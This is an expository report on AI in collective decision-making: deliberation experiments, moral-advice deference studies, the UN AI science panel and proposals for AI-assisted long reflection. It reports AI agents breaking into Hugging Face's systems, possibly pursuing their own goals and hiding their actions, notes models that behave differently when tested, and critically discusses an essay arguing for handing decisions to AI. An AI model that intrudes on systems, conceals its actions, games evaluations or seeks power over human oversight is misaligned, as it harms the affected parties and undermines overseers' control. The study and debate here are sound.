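Of the 761 respondents who at least once showed no interest in joining an AI version, 45 per cent cited distrust or fear of AI, and 13 per cent said they preferred human contact. But they had only read descriptions of a system, and using one might change their minds. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gelauff and others in which people rated online discussions with an AI moderator as highly as discussions with a human one, though that study too could include only people who had turned up.

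### When the decision goes against you

Political scientists call it losers' consent when people accept a decision that went against them. In the Irish experiment on basic income, losers accepted a decision slightly more readily if a citizens' assembly had recommended it. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system could have a similar effect by showing losers who the other participants were.

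In one experiment, 181 Americans voted on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half of them first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, a random half of all participants saw a chart that arranged people who had given interviews by their level of support for the proposal, as predicted by a language model. They could click on a person to hear recordings about that person's experiences. Everyone was then told that the decision had gone against them.

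People who had seen the chart trusted the decision more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood it better (by 0.77). They were also somewhat more willing to abide by it, although the evidence for this is weaker. Their support for the policies did not measurably change. One participant said knowing someone's background explained that person's view, "but I still disagree". In a dispute over values, even a good process may be unable to achieve more than this.

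The results need some caution because people who didn't see the chart learned only the outcome, so almost any explanation might have helped them. There was also no version in which humans did the interviewing and arranged the recordings, which would have shown what AI contributed apart from lower cost. The chart did much less for people who had given an interview, raising their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suspect that these people felt more invested in the process and took the loss harder. A real process would probably have people both speak and hear others, the combination in which the chart helped least.

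The decisions were also invented. The researchers fixed each outcome in advance and picked the people on the chart so that their average support matched that outcome. A few participants suspected the figures were not genuine, but on average the chart raised trust in a process whose result did not depend on anybody's vote. A government could use the same kind of chart to make a rigged consultation look fair, so a rise in trust is not evidence that a process deserves it.

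### Moral advice from a source people distrust

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments with British volunteers on everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online.

In the first experiment, 189 people read advice about six dilemmas and marked their own answers on a 100-point scale between the selfish and the altruistic option. An OpenAI model had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic,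 but the supposed source made no significant difference to their answers. An experiment of this size could miss a modest difference, so the result does not show that the two sources were exactly equally persuasive.

In the second experiment, 490 people first asked an AI system their own questions. For about half of them, the researchers had instructed the system to give useless answers. When one person asked how to deal with lazy teammates, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this system far lower than the helpful one, but its later advice about a dilemma changed their answers about as much.

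In the third experiment, the AI system always recommended the selfish option to the 663 participants, with sensible reasons, absurd reasons or none. A bare recommendation followed by a restatement of the dilemma moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, and sensible reasons worked no better. Absurd reasons, such as that the laptop might feel underappreciated if it sold for only $200, moved answers about 7 points the other way.

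Together these results suggest how people can distrust AI and still follow its advice. People rate an adviser's trustworthiness by judging the adviser in general, but when they have a particular piece of advice in front of them, they seem to check only whether it looks good enough, and they follow it unless something is obviously wrong. The same distinction may explain why Germans, who had only a general idea of AI to go on, were reluctant to join discussions with it, while British volunteers, who had specific statements to read, often preferred the ones written by AI.

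The risk for AI-assisted reflection is over-reliance, or acting on advice more readily than its quality warrants. If people look only for obvious faults, they will reject talk of sentient laptops but may accept bad advice that sounds reasonable. Their conclusion would then be more the AI system's than their own. People may think harder when more than $100 is at stake, but Landes and colleagues cite a study by Krügel and others on a dilemma about sacrificing a life, in which adding a justification also made the advice no more persuasive. That dilemma was hypothetical too, though, so the answers had no real consequences.

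### Agreement without understanding

Many critics of the Habermas Machine object to its aim more than to its results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that the machine's design departs from Habermas's theory, which does not ask organisers to steer a discussion towards consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine overrates agreement, confines participants to a private exchange and limits their role to supplying opinions and rating the results. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, objects that AI ought to strengthen the human relationships in a discussion.

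Two neighbours arguing about a tall hedge might both approve a mediator's letter without either learning why the hedge mattered to the other, and the quarrel could start again. The simulated discussions by Anthis and colleagues suggest that agreement can also be shallow because everyone endorses a statement that leaves the difficult choice unmade. When the agents only had to agree on the wording of a policy, they did so at the first opportunity, and the simulated people they represented were easily satisfied. Lasting disagreement appeared only when the researchers made the agents divide a fixed budget. Real people may be harder to satisfy than the simulated ones.

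DemNext worries that in the longer term AI could weaken civic skills such as listening, reasoning and tolerating conflict, which it compares to muscles that need exercise. People lose practice in these skills if an AI system writes their contributions for them, or merges their views without their meeting. Even a summary can have this effect, and facilitators describe a "layer of plastic wrap" between a group and its own conclusions when an AI system tells the members what they said. DemNext does not want to exclude AI, because a system that translates between languages, or points out that the group has not dealt with a strong objection, can give people more practice.

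Tessler and colleagues accept that people who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy. They reply that people may also be more candent when nobody can judge them, and that the machine's statement is meant as a proposal for further discussion. The statement can record what a group disagrees about, and a human facilitator can use it as a first draft. They leave open whether personal contact is necessary for a good proposal or for its long-term acceptance. Most of the people a policy affects are absent from in-person discussions anyway, so including more of them may be worth some loss of contact. In surveys after the sessions, participants often said they had learned about other views, and almost never reported unwanted pressure to change their own.

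These replies answer the charge of forced agreement fairly well, since operators can ask the machine to describe a disagreement instead of covering it up. They are less convincing on civic skills, because what people say they learned in a 15-minute session is weak evidence of lasting ability. DemNext has no measurements of its own either. It hypothesizes that exercising these skills also leads to better decisions, and calls for research on how different designs affect them. Using the machine gives people less practice than sitting in an assembly would, but most people are never invited to an assembly, so even a short exchange of opinions and critiques gives them practice they would not otherwise get.

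### Real stakes and absent generations

No government had to act on the result of any of these experiments. Tessler and colleagues do not intend the machine's statements to be binding, and they ask whether participants would still act in good faith if real political interests were involved. Lobbyists would have a reason to coach participants if a law depended on the outcome, just as French industry groups had reason to lobby once ministries began drafting the climate bill. The researchers also did not test how ministers or officials respond to a statement that a group has reached with AI, and that response would decide whether the statement has any effect outside the group.

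The questions were also about present or near-future matters, such as the voting age, the minimum wage or the sale of a laptop. Questions about distant generations would be harder for the Habermas Machine, because it predicts each person's ranking from a paragraph that person wrote. People living two centuries from now cannot write one or criticise the draft. Participants could speak up for them, but the simulated election would still count only the participants' own rankings.

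Anthis and colleagues note that an agent could represent a community or a viewpoint instead of an individual. Somebody could therefore build one to speak for future people. But its builders would have to decide what those people want, and those people could not tell the agent that it had misrepresented them, as Habermolt's users can, though very few have.

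## Expert panels on AI: advice on a fast-moving subject

The experiments with the Habermas Machine used AI to help people reach conclusions, but governments also need advice about AI itself. Since 2023 they have set up two international bodies to review what researchers know about AI's abilities and risks. For both bodies, the technology can change a good deal between a report's first draft and its publication.

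### Two bodies and their rules

The older body writes the International AI Safety Report, which countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England requested. The UK government commissioned the report and provides the secretariat, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who won the Turing Award, leads the work. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser, but the experts had the final say over the content.

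The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), members serve as individuals for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel may not deal with military uses of AI.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
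|---|---|---|
| Who created it | Countries at the 2023 summit, with Britain in charge | UN General Assembly |
| Who chooses the experts | Bengio leads the authors, and governments and international bodies nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who approves the text | The experts | The panel |
| How often it reports | About once a year since January 2025 | Once a year, plus short "thematic briefs" |
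| May it recommend policy? | No | No |

The UN panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, argue that recommendations would politicise its evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing. But recommendations are hard to avoid. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) writes that "proactive investment is needed" because AI systems reflect so few of the world's languages and cultures, which most finance ministers would read as a recommendation.

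Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought international forums were converging on a common list of AI risks, partly because of the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report. But the two reports share a leading scientist, Bengio, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report as a source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if two unconnected groups had reached it.

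### The UN panel's first months

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and 2 abstentions. The Secretary-General had picked them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the UN (2026). The UN record of the meeting shows that the American delegate called the panel and the related talks among governments a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The panel had not yet made any findings, so the objection was to its existence. The objection still matters because about three quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States.

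The panel first met in March, worked mostly online, and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The General Assembly had told it to present its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new annual meeting that opened in Geneva on 6 July. There was nothing to decide at that meeting, whereas the ozone panels reported just before governments met to review limits.

Delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers, attended the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline. The co-chairs' summary, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* outlines, lists four areas of "emerging convergence", such as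 the view that no government can govern AI alone, but none of them commits a government to anything.

The panel's central warning was that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do, but consultations before the meeting suggest that many of the governments attending had come mainly to discuss capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The panel covered both.

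### Acting before the evidence is clear

The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", a phrase the first International AI Safety Report also used. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, the chance to act may have passed.

For example, the panel cites an American study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers, but also Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. By the time such studies agree, several years of graduates may have missed the start of their careers, but a government that acts before then may pay for retraining that nobody needed.

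Evidence about AI comes late partly because the companies that build the systems hold much of it and mostly choose what to share. Testing is also difficult, because a model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, and some models can detect a test and may behave differently during it.

The other reason is speed. According to the panel, one study found that the length of software task an AI agent can complete doubles every four to seven months. If it doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

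2^(t/d).

If the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows by a factor of about 3.3 to 8 in the year between two annual reports, and by 1.3 to 1.7 over three months. Over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, even the slower rate gives a factor of more than 1,000, so that timetable is too slow for a useful assessment of AI. Task length is only one measure, however, and danger does not increase in proportion to it.

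The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests harder tests, monitoring of AI systems after release, and databases of incidents. These would shorten the wait for evidence but not end it. Governments could also decide in advance which findings will trigger which measures, so that they don't have to start debating the response when the evidence arrives. Some AI companies already restrict models that pass certain risk thresholds, but the panel points out that the companies set these thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them.

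Another option is to start with limited measures and a fixed date for review, as in the Montreal Protocol. That works well for a harm that builds up slowly, as ozone loss did. It would help less against sudden or irreversible harm, and experts disagree about whether AI could cause harm of that kind.

There is also a case against haste. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel dwells on the weakness of existing rules and so risks pushing governments towards reckless, improvised measures. They cite a US export-control order of June 2026, which forced the AI company Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide for 18 days before officials reversed it. The order came before the panel's report, so the report cannot have caused it, but the order does show that governments can act on AI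 very quickly when they want to, whether or not the evidence is settled.

### The argument over independence

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but they have no such power over the reports of the UN's AI panel. From the start, they disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

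The richer countries largely won, and the panel can publish findings that governments dislike. But no government has agreed to any of those findings, so a delegate who disputes them is disagreeing only with the 40 individuals on the panel.

Tucker and colleagues wrote in July that it was unclear whether governments could filter the panel's reports. The resolution contains no approval step, and the UN has since stated that the panel's findings are not subject to its review or approval. Governments can still influence the panel indirectly, since they appoint its members and can decide whether it continues.

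Independence from companies is harder to establish. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The panel has to judge products that these firms sell. The four cannot outvote the other 36 members, though, and excluding them would have deprived the panel of some knowledge of how companies build and test their systems, which outsiders find hard to get. The Russian member is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank, and Ukraine abstained in the February vote because of him.

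Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not require the panel to publish these disclosures. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of members' interests in the preliminary report. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The preliminary report names four donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. Funding that raises no questions about conflicts is also scarce in this field, and Tech Policy Press, which published their critique, has itself received Omidyar funding.

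The complaint became more serious in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties don't show that anyone altered a finding, and the panel had just published a highly critical brief about an incident at OpenAI. But donors could also influence which subjects a panel chooses, and that would be much harder to detect.

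Clear procedures would help answer such suspicions. Member governments write the IPCC's rules, but they could not agree on detailed rules for the UN panel and, according to Oweke, adopted a vague resolution instead. The panel's officers must therefore both write the rules and apply them. At the February vote, Britain asked the panel to publish how it would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements.

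The panel does not explain this in its preliminary report. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell which points members disputed, although part of the panel's job is to document disagreement. Tucker and colleagues also ask why the most advanced systems and catastrophic risks get more space than the everyday harms of existing AI, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some prominent members. The panel has not given its reasons for this emphasis, though it may have had good ones.

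### What fast reports lose in review

The UN panel wrote its preliminary report in three months, meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, much of it spent on outside review. The resolution lets the UN panel consult outside experts informally but does not require review before publication. The panel presents its preliminary report as a basis for wider consultation, so much of the checking will happen after governments have read it.

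The report contains some mistakes. For example, the panel writes that AI tools have improved education where teachers were well prepared, but its only source is a 2017 article about a programme that gave laptops to children. This does not affect the main findings. A reviewer given a few weeks should catch such a mistake, although the IPCC's error about Himalayan glaciers survived a much longer review process. Because the report is yearly, the panel can correct the mistake soon.

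Thematic briefs are faster still, and Oweke notes that they get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The first came out as an "advance unedited version" on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. It dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were already talking about the breach on 23 July, so the panel took about two months, or perhaps a little more, to produce the brief.

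A summary by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two readings of the incident. The simpler one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

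This was far more likely to get a minister's attention than a chapter in next year's report. But while better security practice would deal with the first reading, the second might require companies to change how they train their systems. Deciding between the two takes slow, detailed argument among specialists, which a quick brief leaves out.

### What governments have done so far

Governments have considered the UN panel's findings, but there is no sign yet that any has changed a law or policy as a result. Some participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues thought the preliminary report had widened the UN's debate from capacity-building to safety and security, while others found the debate abstract. It is too early to judge more than this, because the report is five months old, and nearly two years passed between the IPCC's first assessment and the signing of the climate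 convention.

Governments made large decisions about AI around the same time. In June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers give the US government access to some models up to 30 days before release. The EU postponed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Officials had prepared both measures before the panel reported, so the measures are weak evidence of its influence, though it seems to have played only a small part so far.

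The International AI Safety Report has had longer to influence policy, and there are some signs that it has. According to the discussion summary, the incident-reporting rules in SB 53, a 2025 California law, draw on it and on a report the state commissioned. Participants also said that its categories of risk, such as misuse and malfunction, appear in Chinese AI law. Both claims come from unnamed participants, and borrowing a report's categories is a modest form of influence. California's legislature had already passed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, so lawmakers did not need the report to interest them in the subject. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

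No government has to answer either body. The next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, comes closer to requiring a response, because its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. Governments will then have a text to accept or reject. The panel's next annual report is due in time for that meeting. After that, the Dialogue has a mandate to meet again only if the General Assembly renews it. The panel's members serve until February 2029, but without the Dialogue they could present their work to governments only in updates to the General Assembly, which the resolution allows up to twice a year.

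## Proposals for AI-assisted reflection on long-term priorities

The expert panels on AI review what the technology can do and how it might cause harm, but such reviews cannot settle what people should want from it. Several philosophers and political theorists have proposed that humanity use AI to help work out its long-term aims before doing anything irreversible. Many of them write for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. So far they have produced essays, and no government has had to respond to one.

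### From the long reflection to viatopia

In interviews in 2018, the philosopher William MacAskill suggested that humanity might spend a very long time deciding what to do with its future. *How long is the long reflection?* (Torges, 2026) quotes two of the figures he gave, 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years and perhaps a million years. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) made this long reflection the second of three stages. Humanity would first reduce the risk of destroying itself, then reflect, and only then try to achieve its full potential. The stages come in this order because a safe civilisation loses little by waiting, but could lose most of what it might have achieved by making an irreversible mistake. Dividing up the resources of space or settling what rights digital minds have could be such a mistake.

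In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea he calls viatopia. A viatopia is a society on course for a very good future, even though its members don't yet know what that future looks like. He compares it to a teenager who has no career in mind but knows that a good education will keep options open. A viatopia might have plenty of wealth, little risk of catastrophe, and debates in which better arguments win over time.

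In a footnote he defines the idea more exactly. Let V* be the value of a "best feasible outcome", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go from here. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half of that:

E[V] ≥ 0.5 × V*

A society with a 60 per cent chance of reaching V* and a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth nothing would qualify, because its expected value is 0.6 V*. If the bad outcome were instead worth −0.5 V*, the expected value would be 0.4 V* and the society would not qualify. Nobody can measure these quantities, so the definition makes the aim clearer, but a government cannot use it to check whether it has achieved that aim.

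David Mathers, commenting on the essay, asked why people who are bad at describing a utopia should be any better at describing a viatopia. The example of the teenager is a partial answer, because health and knowledge help with almost any aim. Agreeing on how to reflect is harder. Another commenter, Wei Dai, objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that settling this would take a breakthrough in the methods of philosophy.

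The expected length of the reflection has also shrunk. MacAskill thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field, could do so much thinking that the reflection need not take long in calendar time. Torges has the impression that people in the field now take seriously a reflection of weeks or months. Shortening it from 10,000 years to one month would make it 120,000 times faster.

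### Learning facts and changing values

Torges argues that AI can speed up only some of what people mean by reflection. It can help greatly with learning, where there is a fact to get right, because AI systems can produce evidence and arguments in parallel. People would still need time to digest the results, unless they deferred to the AI. Torges expects many to defer, since the systems would keep being right and those who deferred early would get ahead.

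Learning what one would value after reflection may not change what one values now. Suppose an AI system simulates a woman's future thousands of times and reports that, after enough reflection, she would give up her wish for revenge. She has learned something about herself, but she still wants revenge. Torges thinks that only going through the reflection herself would change her. The simulations might also give different results depending on how reflection is defined, and there is no neutral way to choose among them.

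A prediction of her choice would not help either. If it stays true after she hears it, either she would have chosen that anyway or hearing it caused her choice. She could hand the choice to an AI system, but she would first have to decide whether that system should serve her present values, the values she would come to hold, or the moral truth, if there is one.

This is a good argument against treating a simulation as an answer, but it is less convincing about speed. Torges says that changing one's values takes experience and practice on the timescale of a human life, but people sometimes change faster than that. Members of citizens' assemblies often change their minds within a few weekends, though usually about a policy rather than what they care about most. Torges also accepts that AI could act as a mentor or friend, and a good mentor can help people change faster. But a system able to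 change millions of people's values in a month might feel like a good mentor to them even if it were manipulating them.

Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* accepts that reflection could take thousands of years if the people in charge insist on doing all of it themselves, or months if they defer to AI advisers. Much of the disagreement about how long reflection would take is therefore about whether deferring counts as reflecting. Deferring also affects whether conclusions are acted on, because a few leaders and their AI advisers could reach a conclusion in months and then present it to a public whose values had not changed.

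### Would people converge on good values?

More reflection would be most useful if it brought people with different starting points to the same good values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines whether most people with power would come to understand accurately what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) summarise their view that this is pretty unlikely.

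They think present agreement is weak evidence that people will agree later. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. People who agree on them could want very different things once technology lets them pursue their final aims directly, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after 10 metres and far apart after 100 miles.

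MacAskill and Moorhouse also model this as a random walk. If people's views wander independently from the same starting point, the average gap between two people grows with the square root of time, so a reflection 100 times as long leaves them 10 times as far apart. A reader, OscarD, agreed with the general effect but thought that a slow, steady pull in the right direction could shift all of humanity over many generations. In the model, a steady pull would move everyone a distance proportional to time, which would eventually exceed the random differences. The model cannot show whether such a pull exists.

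That depends partly on whether there are moral truths. If there are, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them to be so strange that people might resist learning them, or learn them and not care. If there are none, different ways of reflecting have little reason to end in the same place. Some philosophers treat lasting disagreement as evidence that there are no moral truths. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* notes that a single lasting dispute, such as whether to give 20 or 30 per cent of one's salary to charity, would not be enough to show this. Reflection that ended in disagreement might teach people something about ethics, but governments would have no agreed conclusion to act on.

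MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that some people will deliberately avoid reflection that threatens their identity, ideology or self-interest. Avoiding an AI system's advice is easier than ignoring a scientific report, because someone who suspects the system would criticise the source of their income can choose never to ask it, whereas journalists and opponents will bring up the report anyway.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade between groups that still disagree. Suppose environmentalists care mostly about the Earth, and utilitarians want to spread happiness as widely as possible. For illustration, say the environmentalists put 95 of their 100 points on the Earth and 5 on distant galaxies, and the utilitarians do the reverse. Each group scores 50 if they split everything evenly, but 95 if the environmentalists take the Earth and the utilitarians take the galaxies.

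The trade fails if both groups want as many resources as possible, because any gain for one is then a loss for the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse think more groups might come to want this once they have satisfied their limited wants. Groups could also threaten to create things that others find terrible, and a majority could ban the trade. MacAskill guesses that the future, if humanity survives, will on average achieve 5 to 10 per cent of its potential, far below the 50 per cent that defines a viatopia.

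### People who take advice from AI

The most modest proposal leaves decisions with the people who make them now and tries to improve the advice they get. For Forethought's *AI for decision advice*, a researcher imagined important situations in which people might consult AI, wrote the advice they should ideally receive, and compared it with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The ideal adviser often challenged how the person had framed the question, asking whether they should involve more people, look for more information or consider other options. It also mentioned important ethical considerations they had overlooked, without pressing them. The real systems did less of both, and often began a detailed analysis before they had enough information to be useful. Since the same researcher wrote the ideal answers and judged the real ones, the comparison mainly reflects one person's view of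 good advice.

People have an obvious reason to act on such advice, because they asked for it. It arrives when they face a choice, so it is harder to overlook than many assessments were. Those who use AI advice well may also become more successful, which would push others to use it. But these reasons mostly apply to advice on how to get what people already want. A minister who dislikes an AI adviser's moral reminders can ignore them or switch to a system that doesn't give any.

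The opposite danger is that people rely too much on AI advice. British volunteers in the experiments on moral advice followed recommendations given without reasons about as readily as those with reasons. An AI that challenges how a question is framed might make people think harder, but it might also steer them more effectively, because whoever frames a decision has a lot of influence over the answer.

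### Handing decisions to AI

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that advice from AI is not enough. The pseudonymous blogger, then a visiting scholar at Forethought, observes that people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely change their behaviour, and argues that they would probably also ignore an AI that told them to take wild animal suffering seriously. The essay adds that AI could become wiser, cleverer and faster than any human leader, and compares letting people overrule such an AI to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

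The chess comparison assumes the point in dispute. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, so Carlsen's many wins demonstrate his skill. An AI system could not demonstrate in the same way that it makes better choices about values.

The blogger does not want to hand power to AI yet. AI systems would first have to show that they have no hidden aims, that their preferences are stable, and that they are good at philosophy and willing to revise their values. They would also have to prove themselves on smaller decisions, such as those involved in running a company. The handover could happen in several ways. Legislators might give political rights to digital minds, which could eventually outnumber and outvote humans. Or rival groups might agree to let AI decide because each expects AI to side with it.

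It is hard to see why people would agree to this. The blogger argues against mere advice because people would ignore what an AI system told them about wild animals, but then they have little reason to give it the power to act on that advice. The blogger replies that people already leave the future to later generations whose values they may not share, and that chief executives hand over to more capable successors. But nobody can stop the next generation from taking over, and a board can dismiss a chief executive who performs badly. Also, if every side accepts a deal because it expects to win, some of them must be wrong, and those sides would want to back out once they learned the result.

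By then it might be too late, because a full handover would give AI control of the legal system. The blogger suggests that an early handover should include a legal process for taking power back. That process would work only if the AI respected it. Handing over power would therefore get advice followed mainly by removing people's ability to refuse it.

The blogger gives three replies to the charge that this disenfranchises humanity. Most future minds may be digital, so keeping power in human hands could disenfranchise far more minds. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of space. And democracy may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions. The second reply is the most practical, because it offers people most of what they care about. The first depends on whether digital minds can be conscious, which nobody knows. People who value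 self-government for its own sake will reject the third.

A company or government might also build AI to serve its own interests and present it as impartial. The blogger suggests that governments could require leading models from different companies to agree on a plan first. Their agreement would mean less if they shared the same biases. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth.

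### A citizens' assembly of humanity

Landemore wants the public to decide what AI is for. She, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang called for global and democratic ways of governing AI (Landemore 2023). In August 2026 she proposed a three-tier plan because she feared there might not be time for a full assembly.

AI companies would first ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI and what it should never do. AI models would combine the answers into a draft constitution within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online, and AI systems would facilitate. In the slowest tier, local and national assemblies would send their results to a global citizens' assembly, which could ratify, change or replace the earlier versions.

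Companies have already tried parts of this. In 2022 Meta held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality. In 2023 Anthropic and a partner organisation had about 1,000 Americans propose principles for an AI model, and a model trained on them was less biased in some areas than the standard one. But only Anthropic could decide whether to use those principles again, and Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote its next constitution.

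Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, her global constitution could not be enforced in court, but campaigners could cite it and governments that flouted it would damage their reputations. She also says that countries or companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips. This threat would work best against countries that need other countries' chips, and would have little effect on the United States, which has most of the world's largest AI computing clusters.

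*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by Landemore and Tang (2026), deals with the narrower question of how fast companies should develop the most powerful AI. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the pace should slow, but no company or country wants to slow down alone. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay will settle for the hare. The table gives invented payoffs for a country deciding whether to slow down.

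| Invented payoffs | All rivals slow down | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 6 |

If p is the chance that all rivals slow down, slowing down is the better choice when 10p > 6, or p > 0.6. If there are five rivals and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, then p = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the country races even though it would prefer a shared slowdown. If inspections raised each rival's chance of keeping its word to 95 per cent, p would be about 0.77 and the country would slow down.

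Landemore and Tang conclude that the rivals need verification and a witness they all trust. Inspectors chosen by the labs and using the labs' own standards could not reassure a foreign government. They look instead to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

An independent assembly might be more widely trusted than the labs' inspectors, but its members would still depend on technical experts to tell whether a lab had slowed down. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that supporters of assemblies need to look closely at which questions suit them. An assembly seems suited to deciding how much risk people should accept from AI, but not to judging whether a company is telling the truth about its training runs.

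Assurance also works only if governments prefer a shared slowdown to winning. If racing were worth 12 when all rivals slowed down, a government would race however much it trusted them. President Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests he sees the choice this way. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes the remark alongside five national polls in which 55 to 77 per cent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed between polls, and an assembly would produce a more considered opinion. But the administration has rejected a slowdown anyway, so a lack of public support does not seem to be the main obstacle.

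The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers have focused too much on random selection and deliberation, and should study lasting democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Lasting publics matter for compliance because parties and campaign groups can keep up the pressure for years after an assembly's members go home. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants to make global deliberation a regular part of international AI governance and has published recommendations for the next UN dialogue. Campaigners in France could at least hold the president to a public promise, but no government has made a similar promise to a global assembly.

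### Can anyone enforce a long reflection, and should they?

During a long reflection, every government and company would have to avoid irreversible steps, and any that took one might gain a permanent advantage. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that preventing this would take something like a world government, which might never give up its power. Even a pause limited to AI would require extensive oversight. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Much of the plan concerns verification, because the parties do not trust each other.

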